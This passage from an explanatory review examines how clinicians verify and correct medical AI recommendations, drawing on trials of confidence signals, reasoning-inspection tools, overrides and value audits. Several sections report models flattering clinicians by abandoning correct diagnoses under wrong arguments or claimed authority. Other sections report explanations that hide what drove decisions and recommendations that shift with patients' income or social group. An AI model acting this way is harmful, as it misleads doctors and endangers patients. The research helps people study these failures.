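Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone. They also slightly outscored the AI, so the signals helped them override it in some cases where it was wrong. Information about the individual case seems to have been more useful than an overall accuracy figure, but showing the AI's accuracy on similar people helped no more than showing an ordinary confidence score.

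Both signals did harm when they were misleadingly high, as the researchers had arranged for half of the AI's errors. In those cases, the odds that participants followed the wrong prediction were 2.8 times as high with the confidence score as with the prediction alone, and 1.9 times as high with the accuracy on similar people. When the signals were suitably low, they reduced the odds by about 40% and 45%, respectively. The differences between the two signals were not significant.

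*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), an article by several of the same researchers and a colleague from a medical centre, draws lessons for doctors from this experiment. Its abstract claims that accuracy on similar cases was "especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident". The original results don't support that, because in those cases participants followed the wrong predictions more often when shown this accuracy than when shown no signal, although perhaps less often than when shown a confidence score.

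Whether doctors would respond the same way is unknown. Guessing incomes needs no expertise, and participants found out after every guess whether they were right. A doctor may wait weeks to learn a patient's diagnosis, or never learn it, so she has much less chance to work out how far to trust a signal.

Medicine also has a shortage of similar cases, particularly for rare diseases. If a system has seen four patients like this one and was right about all of them, its record is 100%, but four cases are too few to tell a doctor much. Cabitza (2026), in *Calibration-informed metrics for instance-level predictive reliability in medical AI*, proposes calculating two figures for each case, the system's record on similar cases and that record adjusted for prior expectations. As a simplified example, if the system's overall accuracy is 80%, a hospital could add ten imaginary cases and count eight as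 right. The adjusted figure would be 12 right out of 14, or 86%. A large gap between the two figures is a warning that the record on similar cases may be too small or misleading.

Someone also has to decide what counts as similar. If a model predicts risk from 20 measurements, a program can look for patients with close values. The questions put to a chatbot vary much more, and two patients with the same symptoms may differ in the one detail that matters.

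### Tools for reading a long chain of thought

Better displays might make the reasoning itself easier to check. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, asked 125 undergraduates to check a language model's solutions to school maths problems. Some read the solutions as ordinary text, while others saw the same steps in one of three interactive layouts. The most successful layout was a diagram with arrows joining each number to the results that depended on it.

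Students with the diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for those with plain text. However, nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked everything as wrong would have scored 90%. A more informative measure is the share of errors for which students identified the faulty step, which was 85.2% with the diagram and 66.1% with plain text. The study provides very little evidence about how often students marked correct solutions as wrong. Students were slightly faster with the diagram, but not significantly so.

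These solutions had only four to seven steps, but chains from reasoning models can have more than a hundred. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool for checking these longer chains. It splits the chain into sentences and identifies which earlier sentences each one relies on. It checks factual claims by searching the web, and tests whether a step follows from its premises by translating both into formal logic. The display marks suspected errors in red and draws lines to the later steps that depend on them.

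One participant used it on a chain of reasoning about baseball statistics. The model had first given a figure with the words "but I'm not sure", then treated the figure as established in later steps without checking it. A doctor would want to know if a model had treated a tentative finding as fact in the same way, and could easily miss this in a long text.

On 13 hand-labelled reasoning chains, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. At those rates, if a chain contained ten errors, the tool would find eight of them and raise about 18 false alarms. Asking GPT-5 to judge each sentence found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were right.

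False alarms could be more common in medicine, because the logic check flags any step that relies on an unstated assumption and doctors leave out much that their colleagues already know. Sixteen people from a university rated the tool highly for locating errors, but no comparison group did the same tasks without it. Chen and colleagues found that users could immediately diagnose plain factual errors using the evidence provided, while subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required subject knowledge.

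ReasonDiag can also work from a summary of the reasoning, though in less detail. With most commercial models, a hospital could give it only a summary, so the tool could miss an error that the summary left out.

### What each aid asks of a busy doctor

| Aid | What the doctor has to do | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Citation** | Read the passage and decide whether it applies to the patient | Advice that the source doesn't contain or contradicts | A sound source applied to the wrong patient |
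| **Traffic light** | Glance at it, then investigate if it is red | Recommendations that other models doubt | Errors the models share |
| **Accuracy on similar cases** | Read a number and decide how much to trust it | Kinds of patient the system often gets wrong | Isolated errors, and errors in rare diseases |
| **Tool for inspecting reasoning** | Work through the flagged steps and dismiss false alarms | False facts, faulty sums and steps that don't follow | Findings and influences that the text leaves out |

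Doctors may not check a recommendation if doing so is slow or difficult. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to verify. A citation to a 60-page guideline may therefore protect patients less than a citation to one paragraph, even if both are accurate. An inspection tool that takes ten minutes suits a hospital team investigating a bad recommendation better than a doctor with a patient waiting.

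Warnings take the least time, but they don't show what is wrong. Suppose a system makes ten errors in 100 recommendations, and warnings flag 20 of the recommendations, including seven of the errors. If a proper check takes five minutes, a doctor who checks only the flagged ones spends 100 minutes instead of 500. She still needs a source, a colleague or her own knowledge to find the seven errors. The other three are among the 80 recommendations she doesn't check, and the lack of a warning encourages her to trust them.

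Current evidence gives hospitals that want doctors to catch more errors a better reason to add warnings than to add more reasoning. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, warnings improved performance when half of the recommendations contained errors. In the radiology trial, step-by-step text did not noticeably reduce how often doctors followed wrong diagnoses. However, the trials differed in their doctors, cases and measures, and the warnings have not yet been tested on errors that a model made by itself.

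Chanda and colleagues suggest a more conclusive experiment on citations, which would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, match only the topic, or contradict them, or with no passages. They also want systems to indicate whether a source establishes the answer or is only about the same subject.

For example, GPT-4's first choice for the woman with the eye mass was metastatic carcinoma, but she had melanoma. If GPT-4 had cited an article on cancers that spread to the eye socket, a doctor could have confirmed every sentence of the article and still missed the melanoma. A warning might have worked better, even without a second company's model. GPT-4 named melanoma when the researchers reworded the prompt, so software that used both wordings could have alerted the doctor that the answers disagreed.

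## Whether clinicians' corrections make recommendations more accurate

A doctor who thinks a recommendation is wrong can make three kinds of correction, each of which can help or harm patients. She can override the recommendation, which protects this patient if she is right but doesn't change the system. She can tell a chatbot what she thinks is wrong and have it answer again, which works only if the model responds well to her objection. Or she can help change the model itself, which also affects other doctors' patients.

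### The arithmetic of overriding

Overriding makes the final decisions more accurate than the system's if doctors fix more wrong recommendations than they spoil right ones:

Net gain from overriding = wrong recommendations replaced with right answers − right recommendations replaced with wrong answers

The more accurate a system is, the harder it is for a doctor's corrections to improve on it. Suppose a doctor fixes four in five of a system's errors but also rejects about one in ten of its correct recommendations. If the system is right in 70 of 100 cases, she fixes 24 errors and rejects seven correct recommendations, a net gain of 17. If it is right in 95, she fixes four errors and rejects nine or ten correct recommendations, a net loss of five or six.

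In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) asked three otology professors and ten residents at a hospital in Seoul to classify 100 photographs of eardrums as showing a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs again, this time with an AI system's prediction on the screen but no explanation or confidence score. The system was right about 95 of the 100.

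Across the 1,300 readings, the clinicians corrected 384 of their own wrong diagnoses in the second round and changed 46 right ones to wrong ones, which raised their accuracy from 64% to 90%. This gain measures how much the AI helped the clinicians. They did not improve on the AI's own accuracy, since it would have scored 95% alone.

Clinicians rejected the AI's advice in 104 cases where their first diagnosis differed from the AI's. In 33 of these cases (31.7%), the clinician's final diagnosis was right and the AI's was wrong. But the study's totals imply that the AI was right in at least 64 of the other 71, so these overrides introduced about twice as many errors as they corrected.

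After rejecting the AI's advice, junior residents were right less often (8 of 48 cases) than senior residents (14 of 30) or professors (11 of 26). The two more experienced groups may have corrected nearly as many errors as they introduced, but there were too few cases to tell.

Disagreement with the AI can't explain most of the 46 lost diagnoses, because in 33 of them the clinician's first diagnosis already matched the AI's. Yi and colleagues attribute these 33 to clinicians reading the same picture differently three months apart. Some of the 384 corrections could have the same cause, since every clinician did the AI-supported round second.

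The test also favoured the AI. The researchers used only photographs that two experts had agreed on, and the clinicians spent a median of three seconds on each. A doctor who can examine the ear and ask about the patient's hearing has information the system doesn't, so her overrides should be right more often than those in the test.

### Whether doctors learn when a system is wrong

Doctors could override recommendations more selectively if they learned from experience which ones to distrust. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease and decided whether to give each one an unproven drug. An AI system had supposedly classified half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. After each decision, the physician saw whether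 the patient recovered.

The patients' labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drug works: share treated** | 89% | 56% | |
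| **Drug works: average rating** | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| **Drug is useless: share treated** | 78% | 37% | |
| **Drug is useless: average rating** | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians' treatment decisions limited the evidence they saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients with the favourable label, so they had only three untreated patients for comparison. They split the other group more evenly between treatment and no treatment, and there they rated the drug almost exactly right. But limited evidence can't be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment they left about 19 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients untreated, saw most of them recover, and still thought the drug worked.

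No group did the task without AI labels, and earlier research found that people overrate treatments when most patients recover anyway, so the labels may have contributed little to the belief that a useless drug worked. The gap between the two groups of patients is better evidence of the labels' influence. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to a classification can be sensible when a doctor knows nothing else about the disease or the patient, which is rarely true on a ward.

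Still, the task was easier than real life in one respect, because the outcome appeared immediately after every decision. If doctors miss a pattern under those conditions, a hospital shouldn't count on them to notice from memory that its software has become unreliable. Somebody would have to record recommendations and outcomes, including outcomes for patients whose doctors did not follow the advice.

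### Comparing two independent assessments

Access to a language model barely helped doctors with diagnosis in a 2024 trial, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. Doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. One proposed reason for the small benefit was that the doctors did not know how to use a chatbot effectively.

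Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, customised GPT-4 to collaborate with doctors. They instructed it to analyse each case independently of the doctor. It then combined the two assessments in a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the doctor, the model or both, with a short critique of each. The doctor could question or challenge any of it before submitting a final answer.

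Seventy American doctors, almost all in internal medicine, worked through up to six vignettes in an hour. The researchers randomly assigned 27 to see the model's analysis first and 43 to write down their own answers first. Graders, who didn't know which group each answer came from, scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

| | Average score |
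|---|---|
| **Doctors with conventional resources only** | 75% |
| **Doctors who answered first, then saw the model's analysis** | 82% |
| **Doctors who saw the model's analysis first** | 85% |
| **Model alone** | 87% |

Doctors scored higher with both ways of working than with conventional resources, and scores did not differ significantly between the two. Among the doctors who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, 11 of them by only one point. The conventional score came from these doctors' first answers, so looking at the case a second time may explain part of their gain.

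The trial is good evidence that a model can correct doctors, but little evidence that doctors corrected the model, because doctors working with the model did no better than the model alone. It also can't show that the comparison table caused the doctors' improvement, because no group used an ordinary chatbot. The doctors in the 2024 trial worked on the same vignettes, but 32% of them had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in this trial.

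The model's assessment was also less independent of the doctor's than the researchers intended. They checked 29 cases from each group. When the model answered first, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 3% of cases. When the doctor answered first and pasted her answers in with the case, the model's list included all three in 48% of cases, although it was told to disregard them. A doctor can avoid influencing the model by writing down her own answers but not entering them until the model has given its own.

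In one exchange, the model had stated that a patient had a fever, and the doctor pointed out that this wasn't in the vignette. The model agreed at once, noting that the patient felt feverish but had a temperature of only 99.6 °F. The doctor and the reply were both right, but a model that always agrees would have replied in much the same way to a doctor who was wrong.

### How models respond to right and wrong objections

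*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of objection on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The researchers ran each case 20 times on 21 versions of eight models. Some versions differed only in how much they reasoned before answering. After a model chose a diagnosis, a simulated clinician argued for either the right diagnosis or a plausible wrong one.

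The researchers define corrigibility as the share of initially wrong answers that a model corrects when given a right argument. Resilience is the share of initially right answers that it keeps when given a wrong argument. A model needs both to be useful in a disagreement. The last column of the table is an extra calculation that assumes half of a doctor's objections are right.

| Model | Gave way to a right argument | Gave way to a wrong argument | Chance that the doctor is right if the model gives way |
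|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 100.0% | 97.0% | 51% |
| **Qwen3-80B, without reasoning** | 93.5% | 74.6% | 56% |
| **GPT-5, without reasoning** | 86.4% | 45.7% | 65% |
| **GPT-5, with reasoning** | 26.3% | 6.2% | 81% |
| **Qwen3-80B, with reasoning** | 11.9% | 6.6% | 64% |

GPT-4o agreed with nearly every doctor, so its agreement was almost no evidence that the doctor was right. GPT-5 with reasoning rarely changed its answer to agree with a doctor, but when it did, the doctor was probably right.

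The version of GPT-5 with reasoning changes its answer less often when a doctor objects. This protects patients from some of the doctor's mistakes but also blocks some valid corrections, so which version is better depends on how often the doctor is right. Suppose doctors raise 100 objections and are right in 80. The version without reasoning would fix 69 answers and spoil nine, while the version with reasoning would fix 21 and spoil one. If the doctors are right in only 20 of the 100, the version without reasoning would fix 17 and spoil 37, while the version with reasoning would fix five and spoil five.

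*EchoBench* (2025), a test of medical models that read images, found that models that were harder to mislead were not necessarily harder to correct. Qwen-VL-Plus went along with misleading prompts 79% of the time but corrected only 8% of its errors when told the right answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went along 46% of the time and corrected 25% of its errors. These correction figures leave out errors that the models had already fixed after earlier, vaguer prompts, so they understate the total corrected.

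In Lopez and colleagues' experiments, the effect of giving reasons with an objection varied by model. GPT-5 without reasoning accepted 46% of wrong diagnoses when they came with a supporting argument, compared with 17% when they were simply asserted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted fewer wrong diagnoses with an argument (43%) than without one (74%). The researchers suggest that Claude may examine an argument critically but treat a bare statement as a clinician's authoritative judgement, though they did not test this.

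They also tested the effect of a doctor sharing her own list of diagnoses at the start. When the list lacked the right diagnosis, models left it out more often, by 5.4 percentage points on average and by almost 30 for GPT-4o. An expert's list raised the models' rate of including the right diagnosis by 20.4 points, but the list contained that diagnosis, so the models could have copied it.

Adding a sentence in which the clinician admitted to being unsure restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost to bad lists and kept the benefit of good ones. The sentence was less reliable at stopping GPT-5 from repeating the clinician's most dangerous suggestions for next steps. A hospital's software could ask doctors how sure they are and tell the model, but this has not been shown to work when a doctor objects to an answer the model has already given.

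### The weight models give to the speaker

In the ROUNDS experiments, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the findings from 1,035 cases and asked for a diagnosis. They then presented the same wrong diagnosis, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours without medical training. GPT-5-mini abandoned 159 correct diagnoses when the wrong one was attributed to clinicians and 20 when it was attributed to neighbours. In about a quarter of the 159 cases it declined to answer, and in most of the others it adopted the clinicians' diagnosis.

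All seven models were right less often after the clinicians' opinion than after the neighbours'. Part of the gap came from differences in wording, but when the researchers changed only how GPT-5-mini was told who was speaking, it was still right less often with clinicians (65%) than with neighbours (72%). Models built for medicine were often the most easily swayed. On exam cases, MedGemma-27B was right 60% of the time after the neighbours' opinion and 26% after the clinicians'.

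These opinions contained no new findings, and the models already had the whole case, so they had less reason to defer, even though it is reasonable to give a clinician's opinion more weight than a neighbour's. The models also responded to how many clinicians held an opinion. When the prompt described five clinicians who disagreed with each other, GPT-5-mini was right 62% of the time if one of them supported the right diagnosis and 90% if four did.

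Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Can Be Easily Persuaded in Clinical Decision Making* that a right answer could make a model less accurate when it came from someone junior. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer Anthropic model, answered 81% of the study's questions correctly on its own. Its accuracy rose by 8.8 percentage points when a specialist offered the right answer, but fell by 4.2 points when a medical student offered the same answer.

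A claimed record of success, which the model could not check, had a similar effect. When the prompt stated that the physician had been right in all nine previous cases, Sonnet 5 corrected 70% of its errors after being given the right answer, compared with 32% when the prompt included no record. It also abandoned 11% of its right answers after being given a wrong one, compared with under 2% without the record.

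Arguments influenced GPT-4o more than rank did. It fixed 58% of its errors when a medical student gave a sound argument, but only 36% when a specialist gave just the answer. This suggests that a doctor who wants to correct a chatbot should point to the finding it overlooked and leave out her title. However, arguments that the researchers invented to support wrong answers also made models abandon about 30% of their correct answers.

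Newer models seem better at resisting absurd suggestions. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), a simulated patient insisted on having a disease that doesn't exist. Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted the diagnosis, GPT-5.6 Luna adopted it 2.8% of the time, and the older Gemma-3-27B adopted it 50% of the time. These results may not apply to doctors' mistaken corrections, which will usually be more plausible than a nonexistent disease.

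Developers can also train models to resist pressure to change a diagnosis. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *When Correct Beliefs Collapse* that a model's diagnostic ability did not predict how well it kept a correct diagnosis under pressure, and that extra training nearly stopped models from changing their diagnoses. Before buying a model trained this way, a hospital would want to know whether it still changes its diagnosis when the doctor is right.

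### Editing a step of the reasoning

A doctor might correct the step where the reasoning went wrong instead of arguing with the answer. When Xu and colleagues edited models' reasoning, the accuracy of most models hardly changed, which gives little reason to expect such corrections to work reliably. But those edits damaged the reasoning, so they don't show what would happen if a doctor replaced a false step with a true one.

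Most doctors couldn't make such an edit, because they can't see the raw reasoning. They can, however, write a new message objecting to a step in the displayed text. If the model's reply corrects the step but gives the same answer, then like the doctor with the mixed-up eosinophil count, they can't tell whether the disputed fact ever affected the answer.

### Building a score with clinicians

A short score avoids this problem because anyone can see how each fact affects the result. But someone has to choose those facts from the many in clinical notes. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a method that divides this work between a language model and a team of clinicians and data scientists.

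The language model pulls key phrases out of each patient's notes, and a statistical program finds which phrases are associated with the outcome. From these, the language model proposes yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient lost consciousness, and answers each one for every patient. The software tries each question in the score and keeps those that improve predictions for a set-aside group of patients. The team reviews the questions, their weights and the cases the score got wrong, and rewrites the instructions or changes the data for the next round. Each round took the team one to two hours.

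One team used HACHI to predict which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury, so that the others could avoid a CT scan, whose radiation can cause cancer. They started with the records of 800 children, half with a brain injury, from two hospital campuses, and allowed five questions. The table gives the accuracy as an AUC, the chance that the score ranks a random child with a brain injury above a random child without one. Guessing would give 0.5.

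| Round | What the team had noticed | What they changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | | Nothing; they used the default instructions | 0.92 (0.88 after cleaning the data) |
| **2** | The score used brain bleeds that scans had already found, and whether the note mentioned a coma score at all | Removed children with known results; required questions about the patient, not the note | 0.90 |
| **3** | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Required each answer to push the risk in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
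| **4** | The AUC was 0.93 at one campus and 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight | 0.91 (0.93 and 0.86) |

The most important correction was removing the question about a bleed in the brain, which made the score look worse. Doctors normally learn of a bleed from the scan, so a score that relies on it can't help them decide whom to scan. About half of the children recorded as having a bleed had come from another emergency department with a diagnosis or a scan already done. Optimising only for AUC would have favoured keeping the question.

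The change in round 3 is more debatable. It would have helped with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as a sign of low risk. But the language model supplied the medical expectations, and a rule that rejects every unexpected finding would also reject a surprising discovery. In this case, the AUC stayed at 0.90 after the change.

The second team, which included an anaesthetist, allowed ten questions for predicting which adults would develop acute kidney injury after general surgery. The first score, produced with default instructions that covered only the patient, had an AUC of 0.60. The clinicians pointed out that the type of operation often matters more, and adding it raised the AUC to 0.70. They then objected that "high-risk surgery" was too vague for two doctors to answer in the same way. The final version defined the term with examples, such as an expected blood loss of more than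 500 mL, and had an AUC of 0.73.

The researchers also tested the kidney scores on patients from a later period, where the AUC was 0.61 for the first version, 0.77 for the second and 0.76 for the third. Asking about the operation clearly improved accuracy. The precise definitions did not improve it, though they may still make the score easier to use consistently.

Both final scores beat the existing ones that Feng and colleagues tested on the same patients. The widely used PECARN rule for head injuries had an AUC of 0.75, and the Kheterpal model for kidney injury had AUCs of 0.64 to 0.66 in the first period and 0.67 in the later one. The comparison with PECARN is a little unfair because its designers wanted it to miss as few injuries as possible. It caught 94% of the brain injuries in this test, and the new score caught 91%. But the new score correctly cleared 81% of the uninjured children,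 compared with 56% for PECARN. The kidney score was much less useful at a similar setting, clearing only 31% of the patients who stayed well.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the clinicians, because the team did not run the software for the same number of rounds without their advice as a comparison. On head injuries, the team also saw test results between rounds, and adjusting to them could have inflated the later scores. The leaked scan results and the missing surgical questions are stronger evidence of the clinicians' contribution than the AUCs, because in both cases it is clear what the clinicians knew and why it mattered.

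### Correcting one fact about one patient

A score like this also lets a doctor correct the system's errors about a single patient. A concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as loss of consciousness, and then calculates the risk from those concepts alone. If the model gets a concept wrong, the doctor can correct it, and the model recalculates the risk.

The final head injury score is one example. The weights below are the published ones, but the starting value of −2.31 is invented. Each concept counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent.

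Score = −2.31 + 1.58 × lost consciousness + 0.73 × altered mental status + 0.25 × headache + 0.08 × head trauma − 0.22 × normal gait

Risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−score))

Suppose a girl has fallen, has a headache and walks normally, and the software finds no loss of consciousness in the notes. The score is −2.31 + 0.25 + 0.08 − 0.22 = −2.20, which gives a risk of 10%. Her father then tells the doctor that the girl was unconscious for a minute. The doctor corrects that answer, the score rises by 1.58 to −0.62, and the risk becomes 35%. If the software had instead been wrong about the headache, removing it would have lowered the risk only from 10% to 8%.

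The doctor's correction is sure to take effect because the notes affect the calculated risk only through the values she can correct. This would no longer be guaranteed if a developer also fed the original notes into the final calculation to make it somewhat more accurate. She can also calculate the size of the effect before she makes the change. In a conversation with a language model, her correction is added to the text the model has already read, and nothing fixes how much weight it gets.

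Even an edit that is sure to take effect may be wrong. If the father is mistaken, the estimated risk still rises to 35%. The new estimate also may not change the decision, since a hospital that scans every child above 5% would have scanned this one anyway. And if one misread note led to two wrong answers, correcting one doesn't correct the other.

HACHI's instructions made the language model ask whether the note mentions that the patient has something, so "no" can mean that the nurse didn't write it down. The software learned its weights from these answers. A doctor at the bedside would answer based on the child rather than the note, so the same weights might fit the doctor's answers less well.

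Doctors can change an answer for one patient more easily than they can change a question for all patients. *More Than "Means to an End"* (2026) reports that HACHI's users can rewrite the general instructions but can't directly edit the definition of a concept. For a single patient, the doctor is limited to the five questions on the list. If the child takes a blood thinner, which makes bleeding in the brain more dangerous, the score doesn't include that, so the doctor has to override the score.

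## Whether clinicians' input makes recommendations more ethical

Researchers can count how often a head injury score is right by checking which children had a brain injury, but they have no similar check for a recommendation that depends on which outcomes matter most. Most studies of values in medical AI therefore measure whether models agree with clinicians. No published study seems to have shown, by any independent standard, that clinicians' input made a system's recommendations more ethical.

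### Two patients and one bed

Suppose an intensive care unit has one free bed and two patients who need it. An AI system makes these estimates, and all of them are accurate.

| | 80-year-old man | 35-year-old woman |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of dying without the bed** | 60% | 30% |
| **Chance of dying with the bed** | 20% | 5% |
| **Further years of life if the patient survives** | 8 | 45 |

The bed would lower the man's risk of death by 40 percentage points and the woman's by 25. A hospital that wants to save as many lives as possible would give it to him, and so would one that treats the sickest first. A hospital that wants to save as many years of life as possible would give it to her, because she would gain about 11 years on average (25% of 45) and he would gain about three (40% of eight). The hospitals agree on these facts, so more accurate estimates wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

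If the system recommends the woman, its stated reasoning might be that she "would benefit more from intensive care". This is true if benefit means years of life, but not if it means a better chance of survival. A doctor who reads quickly may mistake the statement for a medical finding. If the text mentioned years of life, the doctor could at least object to that criterion.

In *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Kohane (2024) asked three models whether a clinic should first see a 43-year-old with breast cancer or a 71-year-old with Alzheimer's disease, then asked which ethical principles they had used. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the patient with cancer, and Gemini Advanced chose the patient with Alzheimer's. All three cited the same principle, "favouring the worst-off", but Gemini's answer treated the older patient as worst-off,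 while the other two treated the patient with the more dangerous disease as worst-off. The models picked their principles from a list after they had decided, so their answers are poor evidence of what produced the decisions.

A question that sounds technical can involve a value judgement. In *What do LLMs value?*, Chandak, Healey and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models compare pairs of invented diabetes patients on how well they controlled their blood sugar. If one patient has occasional dangerous lows and the other has constant moderate highs, the answer depends on how bad each problem is.

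### Inferring values from many decisions

A single explanation can mention a value without showing how much weight it had. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the weights that physicians and models gave to different values from their decisions in 50 invented dilemmas. Each dilemma had two medically reasonable options. One, for example, was whether to hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily. Twenty-five American physicians answered each dilemma once, and 12 models answered each one ten times.

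The researchers tagged every option for its effect on four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (doing the patient good), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. An option scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. They then fitted this equation:

Log-odds of choosing option 1 = w₁ × Δ autonomy + w₂ × Δ beneficence + w₃ × Δ nonmaleficence + w₄ × Δ justice

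Each Δ is option 1's score on that value minus option 2's. The weights are the numbers that best predict the choices across all 50 cases, and the researchers converted them into shares that add up to 100%. Someone who keeps choosing what the patient wants, at the expense of the other values, gets a large share for autonomy.

The physicians as a group gave autonomy 44%. Eight of the models differed from the group's priorities no more than individual physicians often did. The other four (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13%. These percentages are rough. When other physicians retagged the options, the top value changed for half of the models, although the same models remained furthest from the physicians. The panel also consisted of volunteers recruited mainly through academic hospitals.

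The models' explanations gave little sign of these differences. On average, they mentioned 86% of the values at stake, counting both sides of each dilemma equally. A doctor who read that a model had considered the patient's autonomy couldn't tell whether autonomy had a weight of 6% or 44%.

The models were also very consistent. A typical model gave the same answer at least nine times out of ten in 82% of the cases, while in 24 of the 50 cases neither option was chosen by more than 70% of the physicians. This compares one model with 25 physicians, any of whom might have been just as consistent if asked ten times. But patients can get a second opinion from another doctor, whereas a hospital that relies on one model would apply the same priorities to every patient.

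### Tests with ethics cases

Some ethical mistakes are easier to spot because they rest on a misread fact. In a well-known dilemma, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life. Soffer and colleagues changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many of the models tested, which are now old, still recommended overriding the parents' refusal, according to a July 2025 summary by Mount Sinai, the New York health system where some of the researchers work. The models seem to have answered the familiar version of the case instead of the changed one. A doctor could catch this mistake by comparing the answer with the record.

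Models are harder to test on questions that divide experts. BMJ's *Testing AI in real-world medical ethics* (2026) describes a scenario about a relative who wants confidential information about a patient. Four ethics professors and ChatGPT 5.2 all chose the same best answer, but the professors split three ways on the worst, so the test's designers dropped the scenario. A test that keeps only questions with agreed answers can catch ethical blunders, but it shows little about how a model would handle the intensive care bed case.

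Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, compared five models' answers to 60 short dilemmas without scoring them against correct answers. Each dilemma asked whether to go ahead with a proposed action. On average, any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time. Llama-3-8B, a small open-weight model, approved 17% of the actions, while the other four approved 39% to 44%. Llama also gave the same answer every time the researchers repeated a question, but consistency is not a sign of good judgement, because a model that rejected every action would also be perfectly consistent.

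### Changing only the patient's social group

Unequal treatment of similar patients is easier to test for, because researchers don't need to know the right recommendation. They take one case, change only the patient's stated social group and compare the recommendations. If they repeat this often enough to rule out chance, any remaining difference must come from that change.

Omar and colleagues published the largest such study in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine language models 1,000 emergency department cases, repeating each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), the models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often advised no further tests for those described as low-income.

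*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the models more often sent patients labelled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments. They recommended mental health assessments about six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients. A sixfold difference is not trivial, though with so many outputs even a trivial one could be statistically significant.

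Some differences could be justified; for example, a doctor might reasonably admit a homeless patient who has nowhere to recover. But the review reports that clinical reasoning and guidelines did not support the differences Omar and colleagues found, and a high income seems unlikely to make a scan more necessary.

A doctor can't detect this kind of bias by reading one patient's explanation. Suppose a model recommends a scan for 60 of 100 patients when their notes mention a high income, but for only 50 of the same 100 when the notes mention a low one. Of the 50 patients for whom it doesn't recommend a scan when their notes mention a low income, 40 wouldn't have got a recommendation with a high income either, and the other ten miss out because of the income label. All 50 explanations might accurately cite mild pain and normal blood tests, so a doctor reading one of them couldn't tell whether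 income had changed the recommendation.

She could change the income in the notes and ask again several times, much as she might remove a referral letter to see whether it had affected the recommendation. A hospital could do this more reliably by changing the income in hundreds of its own past cases before it starts using a system.

### When age and sex matter medically

Swaps of age and sex are harder to interpret because they can change the correct recommendation. If researchers change a 30-year-old woman with abdominal pain into a man, a good model should stop suggesting a pregnancy test. Xu and colleagues found in their audit that models' reasoning rarely reflected edits to a question. Their edits included moving patients' ages between childhood and old age and exchanging words for male and female. On MedQA, each open-weight model's accuracy differed by 1 to 7 percentage points between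 the original and swapped questions.

They present this gap as a way to screen for disparities rather than proof of bias, because a changed answer can be a reasonable response to the patient's new age or sex. A small gap doesn't prove fairness either, because if a swap turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though 20 patients get different advice.

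The audit didn't test race, but *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined sex and race together in emergency triage. Testing combinations is useful because a model could treat Black women worse than its separate results for women and for Black patients would suggest.

Clinicians could make these tests more informative by deciding in advance which answers each swap should change. Researchers could then count a dropped pregnancy test as correct and a dropped scan as a warning. Clinicians could make these decisions without agreeing on how to rank the four values.

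### Teaching a model a clinician's priorities

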